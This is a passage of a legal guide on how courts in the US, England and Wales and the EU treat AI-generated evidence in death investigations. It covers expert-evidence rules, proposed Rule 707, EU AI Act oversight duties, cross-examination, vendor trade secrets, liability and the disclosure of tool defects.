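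Ontario's civil rules may soon require disclosure about AI-generated evidence. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), written by a member of the subcommittee that drafted the rules, describes a framework that would require disclosure of the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. The Toronto Lawyers' Association objected that existing rules could already cover such evidence. An office can save its prompts whether or not new rules are needed.

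### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party calling an expert must show that four things are more likely than not: her specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury, she relied on sufficient facts or data, her methods are reliable, and she applied them reliably to the case. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, confirms in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that Rule 702 applies when a testifying expert uses AI to reach her conclusion.

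To assess a method's reliability, judges often use five factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control its use
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

The case for admitting the coronary tool's readings would be mixed. Its developers published tests on only 21 selected sections, and nobody outside the project has validated it, so its error rate is known only for clean sections. The standards for using it depend on the office's intended-use statement. General acceptance is the weakest point, since few forensic offices use such tools. A judge could reasonably admit a reading from a clean section and exclude one from a decomposed heart, because the fourth requirement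 of Rule 702 concerns whether the method was reliably applied to the facts of the case.

In the armchair case, the judge could exclude the tool's reading and the 77% would still be supported, because two people measured it by hand. If the judge excluded a language model's ranking of causes, a pathologist who had relied on it would have no other basis for their opinion.

State courts try most homicides, and their rules on expert evidence differ. Many states follow *Daubert* or something close to it. New York and some others use the older *Frye* test, which requires a new scientific method to be generally accepted in its field. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in Washington State, the defence offered a phone video that its expert had enhanced with AI. The judge excluded it, partly because forensic video analysts had not accepted the method. A judge could exclude the output of a program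 that classifies wounds for the same reason, even if the program scored well in tests.

The second tracing raises a separate problem. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a forensic expert may not present an absent analyst's testimonial statements to the jury as the basis of her own opinion, because the defendant has a right to confront the analyst. Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such a report without disclosing it, though according to Furman the majority view appears to be that she may not. To use the colleague's figure of 76%, the prosecution may therefore have to call the colleague to testify. *Smith* concerned a human analyst and left open how the right applies to software output.

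### Where proposed Rule 707 stands

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert testifies, but its role is less clear when a police officer or technician only reports a program's output. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) carries the abstract of a forthcoming article by law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who considers US evidence rules mostly adequate but identifies this gap. No rule directly prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. In a death investigation, the witness could be a coroner without medical training who reads out a program's "findings consistent with inflicted injury".

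Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close the gap, but as of December 2026 it is still a draft without legal force. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* recounts that the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a first version, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and that the public could comment until February 2026. On 7 May 2026, the committee agreed on a redraft but decided not to release it for comment yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any rule was over three years from taking effect. The committee heard from outside specialists in Boston on 15 October. Overley (2026) wrote on 3 November in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

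The redraft covers AI output that a party offers without an expert witness and that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements and give the other side reasonable notice. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the output, but in exceptional circumstances other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough.

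Supporters of the proposal, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, told the committee that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Department of Justice replied that Rule 702 covers AI evidence and that the need for the proposal was speculative. Its first point is weak because the committee finds that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when no expert testifies.

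Objections to the wording are stronger. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that the original term "machine-generated" would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. The redraft refers to "artificial intelligence", but its definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions for human-defined objectives. A spreadsheet that solves the Henssge cooling equation arguably fits that definition. Baker Botts reports that the Boston panellists also had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software.

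Some critics thought the rule would let in more bad evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) warned that the text would "open the door to more unreliable testimony, not less", presumably because parties could read it as permission to do without an expert. The redraft partly addresses this concern by normally requiring an expert. Testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for its January hearing called for standards written for machines, because Rule 702 is worded for human witnesses. Others pointed to the cost of technical experts, whom public defenders can afford less easily than prosecutors can.

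A pathologist who testifies in person has to satisfy Rule 702 whatever happens to Rule 707. She can still use the committee's draft note to prepare. It lists what a judge would usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records it keeps, and whether someone can reproduce the output
- whether independent bodies have evaluated it and can get access to it
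- whether the other side has received enough information about how it works

Under the same note, a judge should usually exclude output that nobody can explain, unless an expert shows how the system was trained and that validation studies found a low error rate. Whether a judge admits a neural network's output would therefore depend largely on the validation studies.

### Expert evidence in England and Wales

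In English criminal courts, an expert's report has to help the judge decide whether the evidence is reliable enough to admit. Part 19 of the Criminal Procedure Rules requires experts to identify the information they relied on, separate what they know first-hand from what others told them, summarise any range of opinion, and state any qualification to their own opinion. The Criminal Practice Directions add factors for the court to consider, including the quality of the data, the margin of uncertainty in a measurement, and whether the expert followed established practice. The longer report on the man in the armchair would satisfy much of this, but the one-sentence version would not.

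Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 bears directly on language models. If a machine's statement of fact depends for its accuracy on information from a person, the party relying on the statement must prove that the information was accurate. For example, if a model wrote a paragraph about a drunken fall based on a police officer's telephone call, a prosecution relying on that paragraph would have to prove that the officer's account of the drinking and the fall was accurate. It is unclear how courts would apply the section to a program that depends on thousands of training labels.

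The Forensic Science Regulator's statutory Code of Practice has been in force since October 2023. Courts may take a failure to follow it into account, but it applies only to the forensic science activities it specifies. Forensic pathologists on the Home Office register work under a separate code of practice and performance standards. The Regulator's Code therefore probably does not cover a pathologist's own reading of slides or scans, and it is even less likely to cover the software she uses for them. It may well cover a laboratory that does toxicology for the same case. An office should ask the Regulator for a written answer before assuming that the Code does or does not apply.

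No rule yet deals specifically with experts' use of AI. A working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts, is considering whether lawyers need new rules for using AI to prepare court documents. Solicitors Journal's *High Court judge to speak on AI* (2026) reports that 89% of respondents to a 2025 survey of expert witnesses wanted guidelines on AI. Any rules the group proposes would not automatically apply in criminal courts or at inquests.

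### The EU AI Act and medical device law

The EU's AI Act does not name death investigation among its high-risk uses, but a postmortem tool could still qualify in three ways.

Annex III of the EU AI Act includes systems that law enforcement authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. A program that compares a suspect's account with the injuries might do this, but one that measures an artery doesn't. The annex also includes systems that help a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, to research and interpret facts. In several EU countries, a prosecutor or judge orders the autopsy and appoints the pathologist, so a tool that ranks causes of death could arguably qualify. An exception for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks might cover simple measurement or transcription. These are interpretations, and a court or regulator could decide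 otherwise.

Third, AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside conformity assessment. EU law defines a medical device by the medical purpose its manufacturer intends, such as diagnosing disease in human beings. Software sold only for examining the dead seems to fall outside this definition, though the definition does not mention the dead. A hospital program for detecting bleeding is a device, but its approval covers only the use its manufacturer declared.

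Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Those people must also be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires anyone to measure how often users accept wrong outputs. An office could therefore comply by warning its pathologists about automation bias, although awareness alone has done little to prevent it in experiments.

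These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

US device law is similarly unclear about how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would treat a tool sold only for autopsies. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products intended to diagnose disease or other conditions "in man or other animals", but it does not settle whether finding out why someone died counts as diagnosis. Congress has exempted some decision-support software, but not software that analyses medical images.

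A lawyer who hears that a program is "FDA-cleared" should ask what use the FDA cleared it for and whether anyone has tested it on deceased people.

### What to ask in cross-examination

A cross-examiner needs to find out how the tool performs on bodies like the one in the case and how it affected the witness. Each question below should be answerable from an existing record.

| Question | Record that answers it |
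|---|---|
| What was your opinion before you saw the output? | First opinion, locked and timed by the software |
| Which version produced the output, and can you reproduce it? | Log, stored image, working copy of the old version |
| What did the tool receive, and did that include the police account? | Input log and saved prompts |
| How often is it wrong on bodies in this condition, and who decided what was right? | Validation report, with results by decomposition and scanner |
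| Was this case within its approved use? | Intended-use statement and list of exclusions |
| What did you leave unexamined because of the output? | Autopsy notes, photographs, list of samples |
| Did you run it more than once, or use another program? | Log of every run, including those left out of the report |
| How often do your office's pathologists accept its wrong outputs? | Results of tests with planted errors |
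| Has anyone found a fault since? | Supplier's notices and the office's own re-reviews |

The first question, whether the pathologist recorded an opinion before seeing the tool's output, is probably the most useful. Without that record, she cannot show that the tool left her judgment unchanged, even if she sincerely believes it did. If the record shows that she changed her opinion, the next question is why. A good answer would be that two hand tracings agreed with the tool, not just that the tool is usually right.

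Lawyers can misuse these records too. If a pathologist accepted two of ten planted errors, it does not follow that she errs in a fifth of her cases, because wrong outputs are much rarer in casework than in such a test. Offices may be tempted to stop testing because the results could embarrass them in court, but their pathologists would then have no answer when a lawyer asks how often they accept wrong outputs.

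### Trade secrets and the defence's access to the tool

A supplier may refuse to reveal how its product works. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) points out that makers of forensic AI are reluctant to disclose methods they spent years developing, but a reliability hearing under Rule 707 would probably require error rates, validation studies and the composition of the training data.

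Courts have disagreed on how to resolve this conflict for software that interprets mixed DNA samples. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court protected the source code of one such program, TrueAllele, as a trade secret because the defendant had not shown that he needed it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave a defendant access to the same program's source code under a protective order, which limits who may see the code and how they may use it. The New Jersey solution seems better because it protects the supplier's business without requiring the defendant to show a flaw in code he has never seen.

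The evidence the defence needs depends on the tool. The stored image is enough for the coronary reading, because another pathologist can trace the artery on it. No such check exists for a program that estimates time since death directly from a slide, and the source code would not help much because the program's behaviour comes from its training. The defence expert needs to run the same version of the program on the slide in question and on others with a known time since death. She also needs to know which institutions supplied the training cases.

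An office has the most influence over the supplier before it buys a tool. The contract can require the supplier to keep old versions, let defence experts test them, and allow publication of the results. If the supplier refuses, the office should think hard about whether to use the tool in homicide cases. Online language models are especially difficult because the company may retire a model long before the trial. Saved prompts and outputs would still show how the model was used in the case, but nobody could test how often it was wrong.

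A defendant may have the right to test a tool but be unable to afford an expert who can do it. A publicly funded office could lower the cost by running the tool on slides the defence chooses, with the defence expert watching.

### Who answers for an error

The pathologist answers for her opinion because she signed it and a court can question her, whereas software cannot testify under oath or explain its output. But she is not the cause of every error. She could catch a faulty reading on a slide she checks, but only the supplier or the office could notice a pattern across hundreds of cases. The office is responsible for approving the tool, testing it and giving staff enough time to check its results, and the supplier for the product and for telling customers what an update changed.

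Legal liability only roughly follows these lines. In England and Wales, clients have been able to sue their own expert witnesses for negligence since the Supreme Court's decision in *Jones v Kaney* (2011). The ruling does not let defendants sue the prosecution's expert. US law largely protects witnesses from claims for damages over their testimony, and public officials often have further immunity. A wrongly convicted person may therefore be unable to recover damages from anyone involved in the opinion.

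Suing the supplier may not help either. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a wrongful conviction. Supply contracts often limit the supplier's liability to the office, so an office should read the liability clause before signing.

### Telling the parties about a later defect

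An office that discovers a fault in an AI tool may already have sent affected reports to prosecutors, defence lawyers, insurers and families. Legal duties are clearest in cases that are still open. In England and Wales, experts in criminal cases must inform the parties and the court if their opinion changes from the one in their report. US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the defendant under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), including evidence held by others acting on the government's behalf in the case. Whether a medical examiner's office belongs to that group can be disputed, but the office should not delay disclosure because of that doubt.

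An expert's duty begins when her opinion changes, which leaves a gap between when an office learns of a defect and when it knows whether any opinion will change. A defence lawyer may have to advise a client on a guilty plea during that time.

Disclosure duties are weaker after a conviction. The US Supreme Court held in *District Attorney's Office v. Osborne* (2009) that *Brady* does not apply to a convicted person seeking new evidence. The American Bar Association's model rules of conduct require prosecutors to disclose new, credible and material evidence that makes it reasonably likely that a convicted defendant is innocent, but each state decides whether to adopt them. In England and Wales, the prosecution must disclose newly discovered material that might cast doubt on a conviction. These duties depend on the forensic pathology office telling the prosecutor about such material. The EU's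 AI Act requires organisations that discover a serious incident with a high-risk system to report it to the supplier and the authorities, but not to the defendant.

The Post Office scandal in Britain shows what can happen when an organisation does not disclose software faults. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers using evidence from its Horizon accounting system and did not tell the defence about known defects. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, so defendants needed evidence held by the Post Office to challenge the system.

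An office can adopt its own rules instead of depending on these. Once it has confirmed a tool defect that could affect a finding on cause or manner of death, it should write to the prosecutor, the defence and the official responsible for the death certificate in every case on the affected list, including closed ones. The letter need only give the tool and version, the dates, whether readings were too high or too low, the reading in that case, who is reviewing it and when they expect to finish. Someone should speak to families before they receive a letter, because many will not have known that software was used.
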